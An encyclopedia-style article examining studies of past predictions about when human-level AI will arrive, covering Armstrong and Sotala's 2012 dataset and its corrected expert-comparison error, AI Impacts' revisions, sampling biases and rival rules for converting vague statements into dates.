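# Statistical analyses of past predictions about when human-level AI will arrive

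## The studies and what they reported

Since the first years of electronic computing, people have published dates for the arrival of human-level AI, a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a machine would pass for a human in conversation 30 per cent of the time. Others have since called human-level AI imminent, centuries away or impossible. From 2012 onward a handful of researchers gathered these statements, reduced each one to a number and looked for patterns, to find out whether past predictions can show how far to trust present ones. The best-known study, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), draws on 95 predictions.

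In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) examined past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then investigating the risks of advanced AI. He had encountered the view that the field has repeatedly over-promised. If true, that would have been a reason to move current estimates later.

No human-level AI existed when these studies appeared, so researchers could not compare predictions with the true arrival date. They could count the predictions whose dates had already passed. Otherwise they had only indirect signs, such as whether predictors agreed with each other, whether experts and non-experts gave different dates, and whether the dates seemed to depend on something other than the technology, like the predictor's age. Most of the findings rest on these indirect signs, which are weaker evidence than a track record would be.

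### Terms

A timeline prediction is a statement that gives a date for the arrival of human-level AI, or that a reader can fairly take as giving one. The time to AI is the predicted year minus the year of the prediction. For example, if a computer scientist wrote in 1985 that machines would think as well as people by about 2005, the time to AI would be about 20 years. The distinction matters because if people in every decade answer "about twenty years", the predicted dates move later while the time to AI stays the same.

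If five predictions give the years 1995, 2005, 2020, 2040 and 2200, their median, or middle value, is 2020. Their mean is 2052, later than four of the five dates, because one date is so remote. Real collections have the same problem (one includes a prediction, made in 2012, for the year 3012), so the median is usually more useful. A cumulative distribution shows, for each year, the share of predictions that give that year or an earlier one. In the example, that share is 20 per cent in 1995, 40 per cent in 2005, 60 per cent in 2020, 80 per cent in 2040 and 100 per cent in 2200. On a graph, the distribution rises in steps, and a more optimistic group's steps lie further to the left.

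Confusingly, "median" has another use in this literature. Stuart Armstrong's median date for a statement is the single year when, by his reading, its author expected human-level AI. The researchers also calculate medians of these median dates.

"Human-level AI" is the most loosely defined of these terms. Armstrong and Sotala used it to mean a machine capable of "human-comparable cognitive performance", and noted that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the less ambiguous modern name. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, proposed a more precise definition: a machine that can match the median-skilled paid worker in 95 per cent of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He added that existing forecasts rarely come close to this precision. Katja Grace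 later re-examined the predictions and also found the term used loosely. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, reported that some predictors had in mind near-perfect replicas of people, others meant software that could undercut a human at work without resembling one, and some required consciousness.

At the 2012 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Armstrong gave a talk also titled *How We're Predicting AI*. An audience member asked whether he had filtered the predictions by their definition of AI. Armstrong (2012) answered that he had kept anything "in the vicinity of an AGI", because he had so few data that splitting them by definition would have left him able to say even less. That is a reasonable choice, but it means that two people who give dates thirty years apart may be talking about different machines rather than disagreeing.

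### The original dataset and the 2012 paper

The collection began at the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). When Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, released the data, he credited Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote for Open Philanthropy, and the Singularity Institute with commissioning and funding the work. He credited Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter with gathering the predictions, and Kaj Sotala with analysing and categorising them. After Sotala's work, Armstrong went through the list and supplied the median dates.

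Wang and Potter found 257 predictions, the earliest from the 1950s. Of these, 95 are timeline predictions. Many of the others contain no date, because the collectors also counted philosophical arguments as predictions, such as the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. One of the 95 is Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He classed himself as a non-expert and said he no longer stood by the date.

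Armstrong published the first results in *AI timeline predictions* on the discussion site LessWrong on 17 August 2012. Five days later he put the data online in two versions, with and without his median dates, and invited readers to work out their own dates from the second. His paper with Sotala followed in the proceedings of the Beyond AI conference, and a LessWrong post announced it on 18 November.

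Before analyzing the data, Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research, chiefly James Shanteau's, on the kinds of task at which experts do well. Experts tend to judge well when they get prompt feedback, when the problem breaks into parts and when other experts agree with them. People predicting human-level AI get no feedback, because no such machine has ever existed, and they usually don't break the problem into parts. Armstrong and Sotala therefore expected the predictions to be poor. They checked that expectation against the 95 dates and reported four findings.

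1. Experts' predictions look like those of non-experts. **This claim rests on an error:** the authors misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date as a record of who was an expert, and both of them accept the correction.
2. Current predictions look like the ones that have already failed, in the sense that both place AI about the same distance ahead.
3. The predictions cluster, with about a third of them putting human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the date of writing.
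4. The Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people date hoped-for technologies to within their own lifetimes (in its strong form, to just before their deaths), fails.

From these findings Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of adding anything to estimates of AI timelines, and that anyone estimating them should greatly widen their uncertainty. A questioner at the Summit asked whether this meant expecting AI later than people say. Armstrong said no, the uncertainty should grow in both directions, since a crucial insight might turn up tomorrow. His own 80 per cent range at the time, which he said was not fully formalised, ran from 5 to 100 years.

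For the first three claims, the authors drew bar charts of the time to AI for different groups of predictions and judged by eye that the charts were similar. The paper has no significance test, and some of the groups are small (there are only 15 failed predictions). Two people could look at the same charts and disagree about whether there is a difference worth mentioning. The authors had also already said, on theoretical grounds, what they expected to see. The claims may still be right, but the word "indistinguishable" in the paper's abstract is stronger than the method supports.

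*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) followed as a journal article. It mainly presents five case studies, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, and the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A short section on timelines summarises the 2012 results and restates all four claims, including the one about experts. The same warning therefore applies to that claim in the journal version.

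### The edited dataset and the correction

On 20 May 2015, AI Impacts, an AI forecasting project where Katja Grace and Paul Christiano did much of the work, published the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a revision of the original dataset. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summary results of surveys and entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and added some predictions that the first collectors had missed. This left about 65 timeline predictions. It also used a different rule to date the statements, instead of relying on Armstrong's median dates.

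AI Impacts reported that the median predicted date falls in the 2030s. It also reported that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, although the six made before 1980 probably put it systematically nearer than later ones did. Researchers who work specifically on AGI give earlier dates than other AI researchers, and people who volunteer a prediction in public give earlier dates than comparable people who answer a survey. A predictor's age has almost no relation to the predicted time until AI. The age result agrees with Armstrong and Sotala on the Maes-Garreau law, and the similarity between older and newer predictions is close to their second claim. AI Impacts did not rerun the 2012 comparisons on the edited data. One reason it gave is that those findings were mostly qualitative, so a different verdict might reflect a different judge instead of different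 data.

The differences between groups affect how to interpret the headline median. Grace (2015), announcing the dataset in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, called a median in the 2030s "kind of alarmingly soon" and noted that it depends heavily on who is in the sample, which here depends on who makes predictions in public.

Grace also distrusted the predictions, though less than Armstrong and Sotala did and for other reasons. She thought several of the standard complaints were weak, including the complaint that old failed predictions look like current ones. She worried instead that people may be unable to forecast this sort of event in any field, and she found only a little reasoning behind the dates. She still expected the predictions to be "somewhat informative", since there were few better sources. Armstrong and Sotala had studied largely the same statements and treated expert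 dates as adding nothing, so by mid-2015 two careful analyses disagreed about whether those dates were worth having as evidence.

*Accuracy of AI Predictions*, a page that AI Impacts dates to 4 June 2015, already described the finding about experts as in doubt because of errors in the analysis. The full explanation came in Grace (2016), *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, published on 17 May 2016. Grace wrote that she had delayed it because she hoped to redo the comparison with people properly sorted into experts and non-experts, but she didn't have time and wanted to publish before anyone else relied on the result.

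Sotala accepted the correction the following month in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Sotala 2016). By his account, a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant led to the flawed conclusion in the paper. He was embarrassed by the mistake but pleased that open data had let somebody catch it. He disagreed with some readers' inference that AI experts might be good at predicting timelines after all. He argued that three lines of evidence against this still hold: experts disagree widely with each other, many past predictions have turned out false, and psychological research suggests that expertise in this area should be very hard to acquire. None of the three depends on the misread column, but they support a narrower claim than the original. Wide disagreement shows that many individual dates must be wrong, but it leaves open whether an AI researcher's date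 is better than a journalist's.

Other people had repeated the claim in the meantime and had to correct it. Grace had listed it among the common complaints in her June 2015 post, and she added a note about the error on 28 June 2016. Muehlhauser had quoted that passage, and in July he replaced the phrase about experts and novices with an ellipsis.

### Why the data are still worth study

The dataset is small compared with the number of predictions people have made. In June 2015 AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, including survey answers and individual statements. Surveys are a poor guide to the early decades, however, because by far the earliest survey of experts, as Muehlhauser notes, dates from 1973, well after the first wave of optimism had begun. Few other collections cover the 1950s to the 2010s and also have published coding, which lets readers check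 and dispute how the researchers classified each statement. Armstrong also had no convenient database of predictions for any other field, though he liked a suggestion made at the Summit to compare AI predictions with predictions about problems that people had since solved.

Although the individual forecasts span sixty years, Muehlhauser estimated that about 70 per cent of them come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Comparing the 1960s with the 2000s in these data therefore largely means comparing two small groups of people.

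Researchers still cite the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the pattern of 15 to 25 years from the 2014 article but mistakenly attributes it to "early expert surveys". The pattern came mostly from statements that people had chosen to publish, with only a few survey results.

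## Collecting past predictions

Before calculating a median, researchers have to decide where to look for predictions, which statements count, and how many entries to record when one person makes five predictions or one survey covers sixty people. With fewer than a hundred dated statements, these decisions can noticeably change the results.

### The search

Published accounts each spend about a sentence on how Wang and Potter built the original dataset. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, wrote that the two had searched the literature "systematically". In the 2014 article, Armstrong and colleagues described "an exhaustive search of the online literature" for the years 1950 to 2012. But when Armstrong first presented the results, in *AI timeline predictions*, he called the list "necessarily incomplete". He was surely right, because a search of online material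 will miss any talks, newspapers and books from the 1950s and 1960s that nobody had scanned by 2012. None of the three accounts gives search terms, languages or a rule for when to stop, so nobody can repeat the search to check whether it finds the same 257 statements.

The searchers' social ties may also have affected which predictions they found. Muehlhauser (2016) pointed out that they worked for MIRI, which had created LessWrong, the site that published most of Alexander Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to a circle of 1990s futurists. By Muehlhauser's count, 23 of the 65 forecasts in the edited dataset come from Kruel's interviewees and 18 from those futurists, and someone at MIRI would almost certainly have known of both groups. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with ties to machine learning researchers might have found a fairly different set, and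 he took this as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from patterns in the dates.

### What counts as a prediction

Armstrong and Sotala used a very wide definition. A prediction, for them, is "something that constrains our expectation of the future", and they sorted predictions about AI into four types:

- timeline and outcome predictions, such as Turing's estimate for 2000;
- scenarios, for example that a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy would cause mass unemployment;
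- plans, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan;
- claims about obstacles or about the field as a whole, including arguments that AI is impossible.

The 162 statements that give no date for human-level AI play no part in the statistics.

When an argument makes no testable claim, Armstrong and Sotala recommended looking for a weaker claim that is testable. Their example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that a formal system cannot prove about itself. They replaced his conclusion with the milder prediction that self-reference will cause problems for the builders of advanced AI. This is a sensible way to get a testable claim from a philosophy paper, but the milder claim has no date either, so it can't be plotted on a graph of predicted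 dates.

Some dated statements may not be predictions of human-level AI. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser reread the passage and found that Simon also wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore thought it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI.

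It is sometimes unclear whether a person made the prediction attributed to them. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied having said so, and other researchers whom Darrach had visited complained of invented quotations. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Darrach is nonetheless listed as a predictor in the original dataset, as Grace noted when she went through its entries. A collector who only copies quotations can't detect such problems. Muehlhauser found this one by reading histories of the field alongside the original article.

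### AI Impacts' edits

When AI Impacts revised the dataset in 2015, it moved the deleted entries to the last sheet of its spreadsheet and explained most of the deletions, so readers can judge them individually. AI Impacts describes the kinds of changes it made but not how many entries each kind affected.

AI Impacts removed the summary results of large surveys. In the original dataset, a whole survey could count as one prediction, dated by its median respondent. The computer scientist Donald Michie's 1972 survey of more than sixty researchers was apparently entered this way, with the same weight as one journalist's guess. AI Impacts considered survey medians and individual public statements too different to mix. That seems right, although removing Michie's survey also removed the best evidence of what less vocal researchers thought in the early decades.

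It removed duplicates (the same prediction collected from two sources) and predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart. Grace later named five people who appear at least twice in the original data: the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, the mathematician I. J. Good, and Ray Kurzweil.

AI Impacts deleted some batches of predictions that the collectors had gathered in a biased way. Its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015) describes two cases. One is a public bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that none would. The original dataset includes Kurzweil's side as a prediction but omits Kapor's, although both men made predictions about the same year.

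In the other case, a group of people seem to have had to choose between AI within 70 years, AI much later, and never. The collectors recorded each "within 70 years" answer as a prediction and ignored the other answers. If 30 out of 100 people chose "within 70 years", the dataset would gain 30 predictions of 70 years and omit everyone who disagreed. The recorded date comes mostly from the questionnaire, since a question about 40 years would have produced a cluster at 40 instead.

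AI Impacts thought it had at least partly fixed this problem. Its dating rule helps by letting it record statements that AI will *not* exist by some year. But a subtler version of the same bias can't be removed. AI Impacts gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050, and who expect AI in ten different decades of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it because it is part of the world they are describing, but the other five have no reason to bring it up. Someone who collects predictions from all ten books will therefore find only five, centred on the 2020s, even though the ten authors' views centre on 2050.

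AI Impacts also removed entries that did not seem to be about general AI, corrected small typing errors, and added missing predictions it knew of. It said it "may have removed some entries for other similar reasons", so its criteria for removing entries are not entirely precise. It kept changing the dataset afterwards, so copies downloaded in different years may differ.

AI Impacts reduced the dataset from 95 timeline predictions to about 65. Since it also added some, it must have deleted more than 30. The mean of Armstrong's median dates rose from 2040 to 2046, while their median stayed at 2030.

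The median stays about the same if an editor deletes about as many dates before 2030 as after. The mean is more sensitive to distant dates, and seven of the original 95 fall after 2100.

A single outlier could cause nearly all of a shift in the mean when other predictions are removed. In an invented list of 95 dates, one person predicts 3012 and the other 94 dates average 2030. The outlier is 982 years later than that average, so it adds about 10 years to the mean, making it 2040. If 30 of the other dates are deleted and the remaining 64 still average 2030, the outlier adds about 15 years and the mean rises to 2045, even though no one's prediction has changed.

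The steady median is some evidence that duplicates and stray entries did not produce the headline date. AI Impacts used a different rule for extracting dates from statements, which had a larger effect and gave a median of 2033 or 2037, depending on the measure.

### Claims without a date

The most serious gap in the data is that it omits people who said AI would never come. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong found that no dated prediction made before the 1990s looked more than fifty years ahead. His explanation was that people who doubted AI in the early days of computing were very willing to call it impossible. That claim has no date, so it can't be plotted. More recent doubters seem more inclined to say "in a century or two" instead, which can be plotted.

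Leaving out people who give no date can by itself make early predictors look optimistic. Suppose nine people give their views in 1965. Five expect human-level AI in 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 years, and four say it is impossible. A researcher can plot only the first five answers, and their median is 20 years. In 2005 another nine people give their views. Five give the same five answers, and the other four say 150 years instead of "impossible". The researcher can now plot all nine answers, and their median is 40 years. The median has doubled, even though in both years three of the nine people expected AI within 25 years and four thought it would not come in their lifetimes.

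A simple partial remedy is to use the median, which only requires knowing that "never" is later than every date on the list. If the researcher places the four doubters of 1965 after everyone who gave a date, the median of the nine answers is 40 years, the same as in 2005. A mean can't include the doubters, because "never" is not a number. Neither the original analysis nor AI Impacts' revision plots the impossibility claims in this way. Doing so would require knowing how many there were and deciding whether a philosopher who argues that machines cannot have minds is predicting anything about what machines will be able to do.

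Data suggest that collections of published predictions look more optimistic because doubters are missing from them. In AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the six statements made before 1980 all give a time to AI below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only about 1.6 per cent of the time, so the early predictors look unusually optimistic. The researchers Michie surveyed in 1972, who had to answer whether or not they had anything exciting to announce, do not look unusually optimistic. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent of them expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. None of the dated statements Armstrong had from before the 1990s gives a time of more than 50 years.

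The comparison is rough because survey respondents differ from people who volunteer predictions in other ways too, and because Michie's form, according to AI Impacts, apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years. Still, his survey has about ten times as many respondents as there are early statements.

Some sceptics gave no dates. Muehlhauser observed that most early AI publications give no view on how quickly the field would reach human-level machines, and sceptical authors may have had less motive to write about it than Simon and Minsky did. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist. This is a reason to expect a longer wait, but his argument did not include a date.

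Muehlhauser read the histories as showing that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The collection has just three individual forecasts between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. It does not include a 1977 remark, found by Muehlhauser, in which John McCarthy, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth conference, said that AI would take "five to 500 years". Experts had become much more cautious in these two decades, but the data contain almost no forecasts from them. A reader who looks only at the plotted points sees the optimism of the 1960s and the 1990s, with little sign of what most researchers thought in between.

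### Repeated statements and shared views

Good's forecasts show why a second prediction from the same person adds less information than a prediction from someone new. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" more likely than not before the end of the century, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. Entering these as four separate points would make one man's opinion look like a modest consensus among early scientists. Whatever made him optimistic in 1959, such as his estimate of how hard the problem was, probably still influenced him in 1962.

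If *n* predictions come from people who each made *m* of them, a standard statistical formula treats them as equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent predictions, where *ρ* is the correlation between two predictions by the same person. For twenty predictions from five people, four each, with a correlation of 0.8, this gives 20 / 3.4, or about six. With a correlation of zero it would give twenty, and with a perfect correlation five, the number of people.

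AI Impacts' ten-year rule would leave at most two of Good's four statements, those of 1959 and 1970. The rule is crude, since people can hold an opinion for longer than ten years or change it in two, but it stops a few prolific forecasters from dominating. It also discards information about how forecasters revise their dates, which is interesting in itself. Good's date, for example, slipped by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, keeps this information by giving a separate history for each forecaster. He lists his own median dates for AGI and those of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, from 2018 to 2026. This format makes it clear that a new date is a revision by a known person, not another forecaster's prediction.

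Removing repeat statements doesn't make the remaining people independent of each other, either. The 1990s futurists wrote to one another on mailing lists or corresponded with people who did. Moravec and Waltz both extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match their estimates of the brain's. Two people who use the same trend and similar estimates will arrive at similar dates even if they have never met. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier, but he asked all of them roughly the same questions within about two years. Any calculation that treats the 65 entries as independent will therefore overstate the strength of the evidence, including the one behind the 1.6 per cent figure for the six early statements.

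### Later collections

People have continued to compile lists of AI predictions, mostly for other purposes and with other rules. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page with entries up to November 2023, mixes individual statements and surveys in one table. Four of its rows come from a single 2017 survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. One gives the year by which non-experts saw a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (2026), and the other three give the years by which non-experts, AI experts and robotics experts saw a 90 per cent chance (2060, 2109 and 2118). All four years are in the "Predicted year" column, so a median of that column would combine answers to different questions. The page also has a long list of material still to add, including the optimism around the Dartmouth conference.

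The LessWrong user jessicata, who reviews AI predictions every year, describes the 2025 edition as a "convenience sample". She prefers specific predictions about the near future because she can check them sooner. This preference is good for checking predictions, but it favours short horizons, so the list is useless for estimating how far ahead people typically place human-level AI. The list also includes predictions about other subjects, such as data centres, unemployment and household robots.

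Her list improves on the original dataset in one respect, because it includes denials, such as one forecaster's view that AI will not be doing every human job within two years. Vague pessimistic predictions are still hard to date. She lists the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that human-level AI is "decades away or longer" under 2045, which is about the earliest year consistent with that phrase.

Readers corrected at least two of her entries. One reader asked why a forecast by Forethought, a research organisation, had been given the date 2035. Forethought had described a century of progress happening in a decade, and the reader pointed out that the decade would begin when transformative AI arrived, whereas jessicata had counted from the date of publication. She replaced the quotation with one about the growth of training runs. In the other case, a forecaster whose prediction she had marked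 false explained that it did not expire until February 2026. She moved it to 2026, although a copy of *2025 in AI predictions* on another site still marks it false.

Two lists of missed predictions from 2026 differ in length partly because they define an entry differently. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* counts every distinct statement and has 44 entries from 30 people. A companion Keenable list, with the same title and the same cutoff of 28 August 2026, allows one prediction per person and has 23. Merging each person's statements in the first list would leave 30 entries, so the lists must also differ in whom they include. Both contain only missed predictions, so neither can be used to calculate a failure rate, and both cover claims about AI and automation in general.

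The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an anonymous website, chooses forecasters first and then collects their predictions. It tracks 22 predictions each by the researchers Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner and 12 by Ajeya Cotra, among others. This approach helps because a collector who follows one person closely can pick up the dull and cautious forecasts along with the quotable ones. But these 56 predictions reflect the views of only three people, and someone had to decide that those three were worth following.

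All these lists depend on somebody noticing a statement and deciding to record it. One of jessicata's readers suggested a script to gather every testable prediction that about a hundred prominent AI commentators had made over the past couple of years. A language model would turn each prediction into structured data for automatic scoring. Nobody seems to have published a collection built this way yet. It would have a written search rule that others could rerun, which the 2012 dataset lacks, and it would collect unremarkable statements as readily as startling ones. It would still miss people who never post forecasts, and its entries would need careful checking against the sources. The Forethought entry, for example, correctly recorded the decade of progress but gave the wrong starting point, and it took a reader who understood the original argument to spot the mistake.

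## Turning a vague statement into a date

Researchers have to assign a year to each statement they include. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong wrote that very few of the 95 statements named a year in which human-level AI had a 50 per cent chance of existing. Some gave ranges, some were surveys of experts, and some concerned other machines, such as a child-like AI or a superintelligent one. Armstrong and AI Impacts each wrote rules for converting such statements into years, and for some statements the two sets of rules can give years that are centuries apart.

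### Armstrong's rules

Armstrong's procedure, as Armstrong and Sotala describe it, comes down to five rules:

1. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded it down. "Between 2030 and 2045" becomes 2037.
2. If the predictor gave a year with a 50 per cent likelihood, he took that year.
3. If the source collected several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date.
4. If the predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjusting it.
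5. If the wording was ambiguous, as in "within thirty years" or "during this century", he read extracts from the source and decided whether the predictor meant a range or an end date.

He always used either a year that the predictor had given or the midpoint of a range. This limits how much a coder's opinions can affect a date, and a reader who disagrees with one of his dates can usually work out where it came from.

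The midpoint rule works well for narrow ranges but is more of a problem for wide ones. Good's 1959 guess ran from 1972 to 1989, and the midpoint, 1980, is close to his central guess of 1979. In 1977 McCarthy said "five to 500 years", a remark that the dataset doesn't include. His range ran from 1982 to 2477, so its midpoint would be 2229. But people who give such a range are probably thinking in multiples. Five years is a tenth of 50 and 500 years is ten times 50, so on that reading the middle of the range is 50 years, which gives a date of 2027.

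Ambiguous wording can also change the date by many years. Suppose someone wrote in 2000 that AI would arrive within thirty years. A coder who reads this as a range from 2000 to 2030 would record the midpoint, 2015, while one who reads it as an end date would record 2030. For "during this century", written in 2005, the two readings give 2052 and 2100.

Reading a deadline as a range halves the predicted time to AI. "Within thirty years" becomes 15 years, and "within fifty years" becomes 25. Every deadline from 30 to 50 years would fall between 15 and 25 years, which is where Armstrong and Sotala found their cluster of predictions. They don't report how often Armstrong chose the range reading. Finding out how much of the cluster comes from halving would require comparing his dates with the original wording of each statement.

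Armstrong acknowledged that some of his choices were "somewhat arbitrary" and that some biases had certainly crept in, but he still thought his data were probably the best available.

### AI Impacts' two years

AI Impacts replaced the single date with two possible ones. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year at which a statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist.

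"Minimum" and "maximum" in these names describe what the statement implies, and the person may hold stronger views. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who says "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050". The maxIY is 2050, although this person may think AI is unlikely by 2065 too.

A statement that AI will arrive in about 2045 gives both a minPY and a maxIY. AI Impacts treats 2045 as the point at which the speaker's expectation changes from less likely than not to more likely than not, so both are 2045. Other statements give only one. Someone who says that AI will not exist by 2080 thinks it is unlikely up to 2080 but hasn't said when it becomes likely, so the statement has a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY. Someone who says that AI will exist by 2080 might expect it in 2079 or in 2030, so the statement has a minPY of 2080 and no maxIY.

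It helps to think of each person as having a tipping year, *m*, from which they consider AI more likely than not to exist. A collector rarely learns *m* itself. What the statement supplies is a limit on one side or on both:

maxIY ≤ *m* ≤ minPY

If one of the two is missing, *m* has no limit on that side. Armstrong instead estimates a single value of *m* for every statement he could date. This makes his dates easier to graph but hides the difference between someone who named a year and someone who only set a deadline.

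### Statements coded both ways

The table shows both sets of rules applied to four statements based on AI Impacts' examples and to three historical predictions. The first four statements are assumed to have been made in 2015.

| Statement | Armstrong's median date | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will come in about 100 years | 2115 | 2115 | 2115 |
| AI will come within about 100 years | 2065 as a range, 2115 as an end date | 2115 | none |
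| AI will obviously exist before 3000AD | 2507 as a range, 3000 as an end date | 3000 | none |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | no rule applies | none | 2080 |
| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any human work "within twenty years" | 1970 as a range, 1980 as an end date | 1980 | none |
| Turing, 1950: success in the imitation game in "about fifty years' time" | 2000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| Schmidhuber, 2007: an "Omega point" around 2040 | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |

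AI Impacts criticised Armstrong's measure because its midpoint rule can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although people who use these phrases probably don't mean such different dates. AI Impacts gives both statements the same minPY and records the difference in wording by leaving maxIY blank for one of them.

AI Impacts' own method does worse with predictions that mention the year 3000. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before then is expressing confidence, and may well expect it this century. AI Impacts still records the date as 3000, and acknowledges that readers of the data could easily forget how far this is from the earliest year at which the person thought AI likely. Armstrong's midpoint, 2507, is no better a guess at what the person believes.

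Armstrong's rules don't cover the statement that AI will not exist by 2080. A coder who took the stated year would record 2080 as the date the speaker expected AI to arrive, even though the speaker gave no such date. AI Impacts' method is clearly better here because it can record what a sceptic has ruled out without inventing a date.

The historical predictions raise a further difficulty, because the coder first has to establish what the person wrote and when.

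Herbert Simon's prediction of human-level AI within twenty years is often dated 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. The predicted time to AI doesn't change. It is twenty years if the coder reads "within twenty years" as an end date, or ten if the coder reads it as a range and takes the midpoint. An error in the statement's date therefore affects a graph of predicted dates more than a graph of times to AI.

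Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play the imitation game well. In this game, an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing counted a computer as playing well if an average interrogator had no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

Armstrong and Sotala paraphrase the prediction in two ways. Their paper's introduction gives it as a 30 per cent pass rate by the year 2000, and a list of examples later gives it as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". Both versions replace "in about fifty years" with "by 2000", which turns a point estimate into a deadline. A coder working from either paraphrase would have no maxIY to record under AI Impacts' rules, and under Armstrong's could read the deadline as a range and arrive at 1975. The shorter version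 also drops the pass rate, so it seems to require a better performance from the machine than Turing did.

The 30 per cent in Turing's prediction is how often the machine would fool an interrogator. A hurried coder could mistake it for the probability that AI will exist in 2000, and so record that Turing thought AI was unlikely in that year.

### Schmidhuber's Omega point

Armstrong and Sotala chose Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Omega point" as their example of a prediction that needs careful reading. Schmidhuber (2007), in *The New AI*, listed what he considered the greatest moments in the history of computing: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, the concept of a programmable computer about two centuries later, the theory and first working machines a century after that, and the World Wide Web in 1990, half a century later still. Each gap is about half as long as the one before. If the pattern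 continued, the next breakthrough would come 25 years after 1990, the one after that 12.5 years later, and so on. The remaining gaps add up to 50 years:

25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50

The series therefore ends in 2040. Schmidhuber called the exercise "very naive and speculative" and said that wishful thinking drove it.

Schmidhuber defines the Omega point as the limit of a series of revolutions, not as the arrival of a machine with human abilities. If human-level AI is one of the revolutions along the way, it should come before 2040. Armstrong's fourth rule would still give 2040 if a coder treated the Omega point as superintelligence and found no other estimate in the text.

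In another paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber expected the Omega point between 2030 and 2040, by which time single machines would approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined. Armstrong's midpoint for this estimate is 2035. Under AI Impacts' approach, a natural coding is a maxIY of 2030 and a minPY of 2040.

Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, again gave a date of about 2040, but also expected that within 25 years, by 2031, fairly general problem-solvers would exceed most if not all humans "in many domains of commercial interest". That is arguably closer to human-level AI than the Omega point is, although it doesn't cover all domains. A coder with all three papers could defend coding the prediction as 2031, 2035 or 2040.

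The date of the statement is uncertain too. *The New AI* came out as a technical report in 2003 and as a book chapter in 2007. A predicted date of 2040 gives a time to AI of 37 years from the report and 33 from the chapter.

### The effect on the medians

The choice of coding system has a modest effect on the median and a large one on the mean, as AI Impacts' figures show.

| | Armstrong's dates, original dataset | Armstrong's dates, edited dataset | minPY, edited dataset | maxIY, edited dataset |
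|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

The best comparison is between Armstrong's dates and AI Impacts' dates for the edited dataset, because the collection stays the same and mainly the coding changes. The median moves by three or seven years. The rules should produce a later median for minPY, since AI Impacts takes the end of a deadline where Armstrong may have taken the middle.

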